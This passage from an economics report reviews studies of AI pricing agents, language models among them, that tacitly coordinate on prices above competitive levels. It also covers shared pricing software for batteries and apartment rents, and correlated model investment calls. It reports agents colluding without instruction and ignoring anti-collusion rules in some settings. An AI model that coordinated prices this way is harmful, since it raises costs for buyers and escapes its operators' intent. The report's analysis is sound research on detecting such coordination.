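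GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, so the result doesn't depend on a large cost advantage. Lin and colleagues tested six models from four companies, always pairing a model with itself. Many divided the market, but only a few held back enough output to hurt buyers. Firms also save costs when each specialises in what it can produce more cheaply, so a divided market alone doesn't prove harm.

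In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) studied firms that choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering costs. In nine runs of 300 rounds with two GPT-4 agents, average prices ranged from 110 to more than 180 percent of the competitive level, and some exceeded 200 percent. Output fell as low as half the competitive amount.

Deshpande and Jacobson also tested whether agents produce too little because they are bad at the task. They matched GPT-4 against a program that always produced the competitive amount and another that always chose the most profitable response to the previous round. GPT-4 settled on the competitive output in all three runs against each program. It also invested close to the optimal amount when playing against itself. This is fairly good evidence that the high prices came from the interaction between the agents, although three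 runs are few.

With five firms of unequal size, prices were 12 to 32 percent above the competitive level. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest produced more than it would have under competition and earned over twice its competitive profit. Like the outsider C in the earlier three-firm example, it gained when the other firms cut back. When programs that always chose the most profitable response replaced the agents at the two largest firms, prices fell almost to the competitive level.

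### Different sellers, and more of them

In most of these experiments, copies of the same model play against each other with the same instructions, whereas real competitors differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a small open model based on DeepSeek-R1 and changed one thing at a time, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each setting. They repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs each. They instructed patient agents to value next round's profit at 95 percent of this round's, and short-sighted agents to ignore the future. The table shows prices relative to the competitive level.

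| Two sellers | DeepSeek-based model | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |

Differences between the sellers lowered prices with both models, as the theory predicts. A short-sighted agent has no reason to give up a quick gain, and an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a cut. But the effect was much weaker with GPT-5-mini, the more capable model, whose prices stayed at least 36 percent above the competitive level whenever one seller was patient. Its results are also hard to explain as good strategy. Two patient agents charged 2.31, more than the monopoly price of about 1.92. Two short-sighted agents charged 1.05, barely above the cost of 1 and too low even for a seller that cares only about today's profit.

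Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of sellers and concluded that coordination weakens with four and fails with five. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. Lee gives 1.33 for four sellers in the same market, and the same formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five. The table uses these figures.

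| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Difference | Average rounds to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | +22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | +46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | +23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | +15% | did not settle |

Three agents charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three sellers. Four agents raised the price about as much as two did but took longer. The price for five agents is the lowest that any seller charged in round 1,000, when prices were still moving. So more sellers make it harder for these agents to settle on a price, but this experiment doesn't show that competition returns with five.

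Pairing the language model with a Q-learning agent lowered prices more, to only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level, and the two agents never settled within 1,000 rounds. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one had almost no effect on the price, and the smaller model mostly followed the larger one.

### Markets of mixed models

Lee took the cheapest model from each of four providers and tested eleven combinations of them in a market with four sellers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows, for eight of these combinations, the share of the possible gain from competitive to monopoly profit that the sellers captured.

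| Sellers | Share of possible gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
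| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

GPT's figure is negative because its agents' prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because the agents competed. This hurt both buyers and sellers. Markets with GPT agents rarely settled, even when only two of the four agents were GPT.

Mixing models didn't generally lower prices. Gemini raised them in most of its pairings, apparently because of its opening price. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then nearly stopped changing them, so a market with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. Only the market with one agent of each model was clearly less profitable for sellers than the average single-model market, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level. The effects for individual pairs are less certain, because none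 remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

These agents also rarely punished rivals for undercutting them. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in the round after being undercut only 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents did so 18 percent of the time. DeepSeek benefited from this in the markets it shared with Gemini, where it charged 1.79 against Gemini's 1.85 and took most of the gain. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, a level at which each firm earned less than half its competitive profit.

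High prices in Lee's markets seem to come more from inertia than from threats. This is closer to what critics of the Q-learning experiments described than to the behaviour that Fish and colleagues found. Buyers pay the same either way, but a high price that nobody defends is easier to bring down, because a seller that kept testing lower prices would find that its rivals don't retaliate.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) also tested mixed markets, using Lin and colleagues' two goods. According to Lee's summary, mixed pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash coordinated about as much as pairs of the same model. Using models from different companies is therefore weak protection when there are only two sellers.

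It is also unclear whether telling agents not to collude works. When Keppo and colleagues gave this instruction to two patient GPT-5-mini agents, they charged 1.04 instead of 2.31. In *Institutional AI*, a similar instruction did not reduce coordination, but an outside system that enforced the rule did. The models and markets differ, so either result may be specific to its setting. The price in the first case was also barely above cost, and a firm selling at that price would soon change the instruction.

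### When some sellers are people

A person who sets prices by hand may not follow the pattern that the AI agents have learned. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) studied this mathematically in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*. In their model, N sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, production costs nothing, and the cheapest seller gets every customer. The AI agents start from strategies that none of them could improve on alone. One seller then replaces its agent with a person who follows a simple rule that earns, over time, about as much as the best fixed price would have.

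If that seller's profit was no higher than the median, the average market price falls to at most

(ln N + 1)/N

This limit is 0.60 with four sellers and 0.20 with twenty. A typical seller in a large market earns little because many sellers divide the profit. If prices stayed high after such a seller switched to the simple rule, it would win a good share of the sales and earn more than before. That means it would have gained by switching earlier, which contradicts the starting assumption, so prices must fall.

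The limit falls quickly as the number of people grows. With M people, it is M/e^(M−1), or 0.74 for two people and 0.20 for four, whatever the AI agents do. However, if the agents can recognise who has switched and adapt, a single person may have no effect on the price, even in a large market.

The result offers little protection on a route with two airlines, where the limit for one person is 0.85. It also assumes that the person keeps looking for better prices. Someone who copies the software's last fare would not disrupt coordination. Collina and colleagues cite two laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers used AI agents. In a third, prices were lower in markets that mixed people and AI agents than in markets with only people, because coordination was harder in the mixed markets.

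### AI traders

Investors' own agents resemble the sellers in these experiments only when they trade. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated speculators that use Q-learning to trade a security. Fish and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that such agents can sustain supracompetitive profits.

A trader who knows that a share is too cheap wants to buy it, but every purchase pushes the price up. If several traders know, each tries to buy before the others, and the price soon reaches its true value. They would all earn more if they all bought less. Dou and colleagues identify two ways in which the AI agents learn to buy less.

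One way agents can coordinate is through a price trigger. Each agent trades cautiously while the price is stable, and aggressively after a sharp move that suggests another agent has stopped cooperating. The logic is the same as in the airline example, and it requires that random trading move the price little enough for these sharp moves to stand out.

The agents can also become cautious through a shared mistake. In a noisy market, an aggressive order sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. An agent that then gives aggressive trading a poor score seldom tries it again, so the score stays too low. If all the agents learn in the same way, they all become too cautious, and their profits rise without any threat of retaliation.

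Other investors lose because they trade at prices that contain less information. Gary Gensler raised a similar concern when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Fish and colleagues. But the agents in the simulation coordinate on how much of a security to trade, which doesn't make the company that issued it compete less with its rivals.

### Agents with a share in each other's rewards

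The closest experimental counterpart of common ownership is a game in which each agent receives part of the other agents' rewards.

Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) tested whether learning agents come to cooperate in *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*. They used a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. When each agent kept its own rewards, both learned to act selfishly. When the experimenters split all rewards equally, the agents learned to cooperate. But when each agent could choose in every round whether to pool its rewards, neither did, and cooperation failed again. Companies with common owners don't have this choice, because investors can buy shares in all of them without the companies' permission.

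In another version, the agents could gradually exchange shares in each other's rewards if both agreed to each trade. They learned to cooperate, but slowly when they traded in large steps. With smaller steps, holding around 40 percent of their own reward and 60 percent of the other's seemed to keep them from going back. In this game, cooperation is the better choice for each agent once both keep less than two thirds of their own reward, so the agents gave away far more than they needed to.

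Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, asked how much of its own reward an agent can keep while cooperation remains the better choice whatever the others do. If each of n agents keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others, agent i receives

r′_i = s r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ r_j

where the sum runs over all the other agents. The largest s that makes cooperation the better choice is the game's self-interest level. A high level means that agents need to care only a little about each other.

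Two sellers, A and B, can each hold back output or expand it. The first number in each cell is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A expands** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each seller keeps its whole profit, A expands regardless of what B does, because expanding earns it 5 instead of 3 if B doesn't expand, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. The same is true for B, so both expand and earn 1.

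Now suppose that each keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other. If B holds back, A gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 from holding back too and 5s from expanding, so holding back is better when s is below 0.6. If B expands, A gets 5(1 − s) from holding back and 1 from expanding, so holding back is better when s is below 0.8. Both conditions hold when s is below 0.6, so A then prefers to hold back whatever B does. When s is exactly 0.6, A is indifferent if B holds back.

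If a seller keeps 60 percent of its own profit and receives 40 percent of its rival's, it values a dollar of the rival's profit at 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of a dollar of its own. This ratio is the profit weight κ.

The threshold is the same in the earlier Cournot example if each firm can only choose between 30 units, the competitive output, and 22.5, half of what a monopolist would produce. If both produce 22.5, each earns 1,012.5. If A produces 30 and B produces 22.5, A earns 1,125 and B earns 843.75. A therefore gains 112.5 and costs B 168.75, so A stays at 22.5 once κ exceeds 112.5/168.75, or two thirds. The change is sudden because the firms have only two choices. If they could choose any output, they would cut back gradually as κ rises, as in the earlier table.

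The threshold of two thirds is slightly below the average weight of almost 0.7 that Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson calculated for S&P 500 companies in 2017. If companies acted on that weight and faced this game, they could get most of the way to a monopoly without coordinating. But the studies of airlines and cereal found that companies give rivals' profits less than the full weight. The threshold would also be different with other payoffs.

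The number of agents also matters less than it seems. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues analyse, an agent can keep 75 percent of its reward with two players but only 60 percent with three. The rest is split equally among the other players, so in both cases an agent gives each other player's reward one third as much weight as its own. If each player's choice affects only one other player, each needs to share only with the right one and can still keep 75 percent. A common owner likewise needs stakes only in the companies that take customers from each other.

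Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated how much of their own reward agents can keep and still learn to cooperate in video-game-like worlds where they learn everything by playing. In one, Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if someone takes the last one in a patch. When the agents kept all their own rewards, they stripped the patches. The researchers then raised the shared part in steps, and the agents learned restraint once they kept about 29 percent, which meant each valued another agent's apple at 0.4 of its own. In a second world, Clean Up, where someone has to clean a river before apples can grow, the share they kept had to fall to 25 percent, so that each valued another agent's apple at half its own.

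These thresholds are for agents that had already learned to be selfish. Agents that had never met others learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. Pricing agents that start out under common ownership might therefore need a smaller shared stake than agents with years of competition behind them. In a third environment, which involved mushrooms, sharing slightly lowered the total reward because selfish agents already had good reasons to do what was best for everyone.

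### The buyers are missing

In these games, cooperation counts as the best outcome because it gives the players the highest total reward. This makes sense in the apple game, where everyone affected is a player. In a market, the players are the sellers. Buyers have no moves and no rewards, so the total doesn't include what happens to them.

When both firms in the Cournot example make 22.5 units instead of 30, their combined profit rises by 225. Consumer surplus falls from 1,800 to 1,012.5, so buyers lose 787.5, three and a half times what the firms gain. A researcher who counted only the firms' payoffs would record a successful solution to a social dilemma. Much of the research on cooperative AI aims to make agents better at reaching outcomes like this one, and whether that is good depends on how those outcomes affect people outside the game.

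### From sellers to shareholders

The pricing experiments rely on many rounds, fast feedback and direct control over the price. An agent that votes a fund's shares has none of these. The quickest markets in Lee's experiment, with four Claude agents, settled within 10 to 15 rounds, which would take 10 to 15 years at one round per annual meeting. By the time a vote affected fares, if it ever did, many other things would have affected them too. The agent could hardly tell whether another fund had voted for tougher competition, let alone punish that fund. Voting agents are therefore unlikely to learn tacit coordination from experience the way pricing agents do.

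Training could still leave a language model with a tendency to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues found that agents' concerns about price wars raised prices even though nobody had asked the agents to avoid one. A model with this tendency might advise a fund to vote against a chief executive who wants to cut fares. The finding about wording probably carries over too, because a voting agent also works from written instructions. A phrase about long-run value could change its recommendations in ways the fund didn't intend. These studies didn't test voting, so applying their findings to it is a guess.

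The reward-sharing results apply more directly to the theory of common ownership, but they don't test its weakest step, which is how shareholders' interest in rivals' profits affects a firm's prices. In the experiments, the agent that receives part of a rival's reward also decides what to do. When a fund owns shares in competing airlines, the fund receives the shared profits but someone else sets the fares. If an airline tells its pricing agent to maximise the airline's own profit, the agent's κ (the weight it puts on rivals' profits) is zero, whoever owns the shares. The results would apply almost fully if the airline included rivals' profits in the agent's objective, or rewarded the agent for the returns on the whole portfolios of the airline's shareholders.

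None of these experiments gave language-model sellers a stake in each other's profits. According to the repeated-game calculations, such a stake would make coordination only slightly easier when firms choose output, but much easier when they set prices for identical products. Researchers could test both predictions cheaply by telling each agent to count a fraction of its rival's profit as its own.

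## When competing firms or investors rely on the same AI provider

Two airlines with no shareholder in common can license their pricing software from the same company. The provider could link their fares in three ways. It could design the software to maximise its clients' joint profit, so that each airline's fare takes into account its effect on the other's profit. It could pool confidential data, so that one airline's fare depends on the other's bookings. Even if it does neither, the fares may move together because the same program responds to the same public news in the same way.

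The joint-profit design most closely resembles common ownership. It leads airline A to put a positive weight (κ) on airline B's profit, even though no investor owns shares in both and the link would not appear in any shareholder register.

### What a provider gains from higher prices

Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, asked whether a provider that maximises its own licence fees would design its software to recommend higher prices. In their model, the provider can tell strong demand from weak in each part of the market, and firms without its software can't. Clients may ignore a recommended price, but the provider then refuses to serve them again.

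Suppose many similar hotels each sell a − 2p + P rooms a night, where p is the hotel's own price, P is the average price at its rivals, and a is 70 on quiet nights and 130 on busy ones. A room costs $10 to service. All the hotels use pricing software and care almost as much about future profits as about today's. The model then gives these prices:

| Who designs the software | Quiet night | Busy night | Average |
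|---|---|---|---|
| Each hotel for itself | $30 | $50 | $40 |
| One provider, to maximise its fees | $25 | $55 | $40 |
| One provider, to maximise the hotels' joint profit | $40 | $70 | $55 |

A provider that maximises its fee leaves the average price unchanged. A hotel will pay up to the difference between its profit with the software and its profit without it. If the software raised the average price, a hotel without it could undercut the others and gain more than they did, so the licence would be worth less. Making prices more sensitive to demand raises the value of the licence, because a hotel without the software can't tell high-demand nights from low-demand ones.

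Guests still lose a little, because most rooms sell on the night when the price has gone up. Over one quiet and one busy night, each hotel sells 120 rooms under either of the first two designs, but its guests pay $5,250 instead of $5,200. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, an earlier paper that models two firms, also found that making prices more sensitive to demand lowers consumer welfare and raises industry profit, especially when the products are close substitutes.

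The result depends on what the provider maximises. A provider that works for colluding clients would raise the average price, as in the last row. Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, argues that a provider may even have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' knowledge. (Harrington has worked for a defendant in a lawsuit over such software, though nobody connected with that case funded the 2025 study.)

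*Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) studies what happens when pricing software is allowed to use rivals' data. A's fare then responds to a surge in bookings at B as well as at A, and the two fares become more correlated. This sharing hurts consumers more when a common provider designs the software than when each firm designs its own. It also lowers overall welfare under a common provider, whereas it raises welfare under independent design.

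Fares that move together therefore don't reveal which mechanism caused them to. A researcher has to estimate whether each firm could have earned more by acting only for itself.

### Batteries with the same bidding software

Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, did this for large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market. The batteries tend to charge during the day, when solar power is plentiful, and sell in the evening. Every five minutes, an auction in each region sets a single price, equal to the most expensive offer needed to meet demand. A battery's offer divides its capacity among up to ten price bands, and any capacity in bands above the final price goes unsold.

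Battery owners usually leave bidding to autobidding software, which calculates and submits bids based on the owners' limits and risk tolerance. Eschenbaum used public documents, such as investor filings, to match 42 batteries to 11 providers. Two systems, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two thirds of the matched batteries' capacity. The data cover April 2025 to February 2026.

Batteries with the same provider tended to revise their bids at similar times. In July 2025 the market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. The correlation in the timing of revised bids then rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for batteries that shared both a provider and a region, while it stayed around 0.04 for batteries in the same region with different providers. Software that acted only in each owner's interest could produce the same pattern, since it would process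 the new data in the same way for every client. The extra information also made the batteries more efficient. The share of sampled cases in which owners could have gained more than a dollar by altering their energy bids fell from 21.7 percent to 8.8 percent.

To find out whose profits the software was maximising, Eschenbaum ran a conduct test, which begins by estimating the value of stored energy. A battery that holds back at 6 p.m. may simply be saving its energy for a better price at 7 p.m. For each battery, Eschenbaum worked backwards from the end of the day to estimate V, the value of holding an amount S of energy in market conditions x:

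V_t(S, x) = max { profit now + δ E[V_{t+1}(S′, x′)] }

The maximum is over S′, the energy left for the next five minutes. E is the average over possible market conditions, and δ discounts later profit. The slope of V shows how much later profit is lost by selling one more unit now.

Eschenbaum then changed one battery's bid, taking 10, 25 or 50 percent of the capacity priced just above the market price and lowering it to that price. Eschenbaum kept every other bid the same and reran the auction on an open-source copy of the market operator's software. With the real bids, this copy typically came within 5 cents per megawatt-hour of the official price, so its results for altered bids are probably accurate. (All amounts in this study are in Australian dollars.) The new result shows how much every battery in the region would have gained or lost, including any change in the value of its remaining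 energy.

Suppose the altered bid would have earned the battery's owner $100 more, but would also have lowered the price and cost other owners with the same provider $125. Software that worked only for this owner should have made the change. Leaving the bid alone makes sense only if the software counts each dollar of the other owners' losses as at least 80 cents. If κ is this weight (Eschenbaum writes λ), the actual bid is consistent with κ when, on average,

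gain to the owner + κ × change in same-provider rivals' profits ≤ 0

No value of κ satisfies this in every case, so the estimate is the value between 0 and 1 that minimizes the squared violations. Eschenbaum applied the test to 49,481 altered bids from 19 Tesla and Fluence batteries between 4 and 10 p.m., when batteries influence prices most.

The estimated weight was at least 0.75, and mostly 1, when a provider ran between roughly 30 and 70 percent of the battery capacity offered close to the market price. Throughout this range, Eschenbaum could reject the hypothesis that the software served each owner separately. Below 30 percent, counting the rivals' profits barely helped explain the bids, even though the sample was large enough to detect an effect as large as the one found between 30 and 70 percent. Above 70 percent, one owner usually dominated the provider's capacity, and too few cases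 remained to test.

These shares exclude gas and hydro plants, so 30 percent of near-margin battery capacity is a much smaller share of the whole electricity market. A concentration measure based only on ownership would count these batteries as independent competitors.

### Other reasons to hold back

A battery might hold back because selling carries a hidden cost, such as extra wear or a private contract. Eschenbaum calculated how large this cost would have to be to match rivals' profits as an explanation for the bids. For comparison, varying the details of the calculation changed the estimated value of stored energy by at most about $11 per megawatt-hour. For Tesla, the hidden cost would have to be $16 in one of the four ranges of provider share and $59 in another, and no finite cost would be enough in the other two. Fluence's results are less clear-cut, because the required cost was only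 $8 when its share was between 30 and 40 percent, compared with $11, $15 and $28 in the other ranges. A hidden cost could therefore explain Fluence's behaviour just above the threshold, which makes the threshold's exact position less certain.

The evidence was strongest for bids revised within 15 minutes of the auction, when forecasts are accurate, and disappeared for bids submitted more than an hour ahead. This counts against another possible explanation, that the bids look foolish only in hindsight, once the price is known.

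The most convincing check uses placebo groups. A lower price hurts every battery that is selling, so adding any group's losses to the calculation might seem to explain the restraint. Eschenbaum built 500 placebo groups from batteries with other providers, matched to the real group in number and capacity. None explained the bids as well as the real group did. Eschenbaum also found a weight of about 1 on other batteries with the same owner, as expected if the method works.

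The restraint costs consumers about $5.5 million a year, $3.1 million from batteries using Tesla's software and $2.4 million from those using Fluence's. Eschenbaum took the altered bid that would have earned each owner the most, calculated how far it would have lowered the price, and multiplied that reduction by the region's demand. The median reduction was $1.28 per megawatt-hour. The cost is a partial-equilibrium estimate because the method changes one bid at a time and doesn't let competitors respond. Eschenbaum considers it conservative, since fully coordinated bidding would withhold more capacity, and expects the cost to grow as Australia builds more batteries.

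The study has other limits. Only Tesla and Fluence served enough separate owners in one region for the test to work, and Eschenbaum couldn't see whether a battery had changed provider. He didn't measure how often owners override the software, but inferred from the complexity of the bids that they rarely do. The test also doesn't explain how the software came to protect other clients' profits. Harrington and Ortner's fee-maximising provider would have no reason to do this. A provider that took a share of its clients' revenue might, but we can't tell from the bids whether Tesla or Fluence chose this outcome or it emerged from how the software optimises.

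### Apartment rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found a similar pattern among US landlords. They traced which building managers adopted pricing software between 2005 and 2019. Nearly all users in that period had either RealPage's YieldStar or a rival product, LRO. RealPage has since faced several antitrust lawsuits.

Some of what the software did was ordinary good pricing. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it cut rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings that didn't. Coordination would have kept rents up, so it's hard to explain that result by coordination. In the recovery, buildings that used the software charged more and had more empty units than similar buildings.

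Other results point towards coordination. Adopters charged higher rents and had lower occupancy where more of the neighbouring buildings used the same software. Neighbours' use of the other company's software had no significant effect. Because shared costs could also cause this pattern, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand and used the pairwise test that Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson had applied to breakfast cereal. Before RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, rents among users of each product were better explained by users maximising their joint profits than by each maximising its own, but there was no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. After the purchase, the test did not find full coordination across the combined group, perhaps because RealPage still ran the two systems separately.

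Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised the average rent on 4.2 million homes by $25 a month in 2019. They put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying their rounded figures gives about $1.3 billion. They stress that "coordination" here describes the level of prices, and that they did not detect any act of coordinating.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), also tried to isolate the effect of coordination and found a much higher figure. A summary by the housing charity NLIHC, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, gives the figure as $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. An article in PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, explains why the effect could be as small as $25. When most apartments are full, a landlord who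 raises the rent loses few tenants because rivals have little room for them, so coordination adds less to rents.

The battery study is the stronger test of conduct because Eschenbaum observed the bids and could rerun the auctions, while Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer landlords' profits from a model of what renters want. The two studies used different methods in very different markets, but both found joint-profit behaviour among clients of the same provider. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are working out how much of the rise in rents pooled information alone could explain.

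### How alike language models decide

Autobidding and rental software are specialised products, but investors' tools increasingly use general-purpose language models. Two of these tools may give similar answers even when they run on models from different companies.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to a share being cheap or expensive, then measured how similar the rest was between each pair of models. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. The 21 pairs reuse the same seven models, so they provide weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would.

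This similarity limits how much an investor gains by consulting several models. If N models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was about 0.010. Averaging ten such models would therefore reduce the variance by a little under half, compared with 90 percent for ten independent models.

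Whether the similarity does harm depends on the information the models receive. In simulated markets, prices tracked the true value of a share better as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When Ross and colleagues gave every model the same false commentary, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. *Fin-Bias* (2026) found a related effect with real research reports. When a report included the analyst's rating, many models' ratings agreed with it more than 90 percent of the time, and agreement was lower when the researchers removed the rating.

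In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three calls were "buy" 97 percent of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so by Zhang's measure the three together were worth 1.03 independent opinions.

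These figures overstate how alike the models are because they leave out every case in which at least one model said "hold". Over the whole period, 27.5 percent of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", compared with 1.8 percent of Claude's, and most of DeepSeek's "sell" calls must have come when another model said "hold". Three models that nearly always say "buy" will also be right or wrong together, whatever their reasons. Even so, the study shows that an investor is badly mistaken to treat a unanimous "buy" as three separate opinions.

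Other evidence suggests that AI agents' decisions vary more. In *TrustTrade* (2026), trading agents that saw identical market conditions often made different decisions, and the differences persisted across agent designs and sources of information. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did. Models' decisions could still be correlated, because models can reach the same answer without following each other. The survey found no study that recorded coordination between firms' agents in a live market.

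An asset manager can have this problem internally. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a system in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method and another agent acts as chief investment officer. It warns that if all of them use the same language model, their apparent variety could conceal "a single hidden bet". It proposes using several models and combining them with conventional optimisation software. Ross and colleagues' results suggest that the software would help more, since capable models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

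### From bids to votes

None of these studies measured how language models vote at shareholder meetings, but the theory shows how a shared provider could affect those votes. Suppose fund X owns 20 percent of airline A, fund Y owns 20 percent of airline B, and each airline has a founder with another 20 percent. Small investors own the rest. No large investor has shares in both airlines, so κ is practically 0. Then suppose both funds let one provider's software cast their votes, and the software maximises the combined value of its clients' holdings. The two stakes then have the same effect as one fund owning 20 percent of each airline. Under proportional control, κ rises to 0.5, as in the earlier example of a common owner.

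This requires software that adds its clients' interests together. If the software considers each fund's holdings separately, κ stays at 0, even when X and Y use identical copies of it.

Identical copies of a model could still make many small shareholders vote as a block. Suppose ten funds each own 2 percent of an airline, and each fund's software has a 30 percent chance of misjudging a pay plan. If the mistakes are independent, all ten funds get it wrong about six times in a million. If the software always makes the same mistake for everyone, all ten get it wrong 30 percent of the time, and they vote 20 percent of the airline's shares the wrong way. A shared error could also make airlines compete harder, for example if the model overrates bonuses tied to profit. Passengers would lose only if the error tended to soften competition, like the aversion to price wars that Fish and colleagues found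 in pricing agents.

Parts of the battery case apply fairly well to voting:

| Condition | Batteries | Shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|
| Common provider | Two systems run two thirds of the matched capacity | Two proxy advisers have over 90 percent of the market, and in-house tools may share a few language models |
| Common signals | Public data on prices and stored energy | The same company filings |
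| Few overrides | Likely, because bids are complex and change every few minutes | About 40 percent of ISS clients vote almost exactly as it recommends |
| Frequent decisions | 288 auctions a day | Usually one meeting a year |
| Control over the price | The bid can set it directly | Airline staff set fares |

Overrides are easier in voting, because an asset manager usually has weeks to read a proposal. Voting agents get too little feedback to learn tacit coordination, and for the same reason they could hardly learn from experience that protecting other clients is profitable. Someone would have to give them that goal deliberately, or the model would have to acquire it in training.

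The provider's incentives are different too. A company that sells access to a general-purpose language model earns no more when air fares rise, and it has no obvious reason to combine its clients' interests. A specialised voting service might more plausibly do so, because Forsbacka's theory of proxy advice assumes that an adviser tries to make its clients richer as a group. We can't use the 30 percent threshold to estimate how many votes such a service would need to handle, because the threshold comes from how batteries compete to set the price of electricity.

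Engagement offers more scope for pooling data. Several asset managers might keep their notes from private company meetings in the same AI system. If the system draws on all of the notes, something airline A's executives told one asset manager could shape the advice another gives to airline B. A's plans could then affect B's decisions even if the two asset managers never spoke. The provider could prevent this by keeping each client's notes separate, whichever language model it used.

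## How coordination through shared stakes could be detected

An authority that suspects shared stakes or shared software are weakening competition can start with public filings. These are easy to check but flag far too many markets, so they are mainly useful for deciding which markets to investigate further. Better evidence requires private cost data or access to the AI agent itself.

### Mapping who owns what

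US investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares report their holdings every quarter on the public Form 13F. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024), the form lists each company, the type of security, the number of shares, their value, and whether the manager has sole or shared authority to vote them. Managers have 45 days after the quarter ends to file, and the form leaves out short positions, foreign-listed shares and private placements (HedgeTrace, *What is a 13F Filing?*). A fund that has bet against airline A therefore appears to have no position in A. The form includes some options but not swaps, which can let a fund profit from an airline's gains without owning its shares.

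People who invest only their own money don't file Form 13F, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F*. This can badly distort estimates of the profit weight κ. In the earlier example, a fund owned 20 percent of both A and B, each airline had a founder with another 20 percent, and κ was 0.5. An analyst who used only 13F data would miss the founders and calculate a κ of almost 1.

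The founders do appear in Schedules 13D and 13G, which holders of more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares must file. Passive investors generally use 13G, and those who may seek control use 13D. Combining these with 13F data and the forms that company insiders file gives a much better picture of ownership, but it still omits private companies. In Wyoming's South Powder River Basin, private companies produced about 37 percent of the coal in 2022, according to the states' lawsuit against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which Ederer and Tecu summarise.

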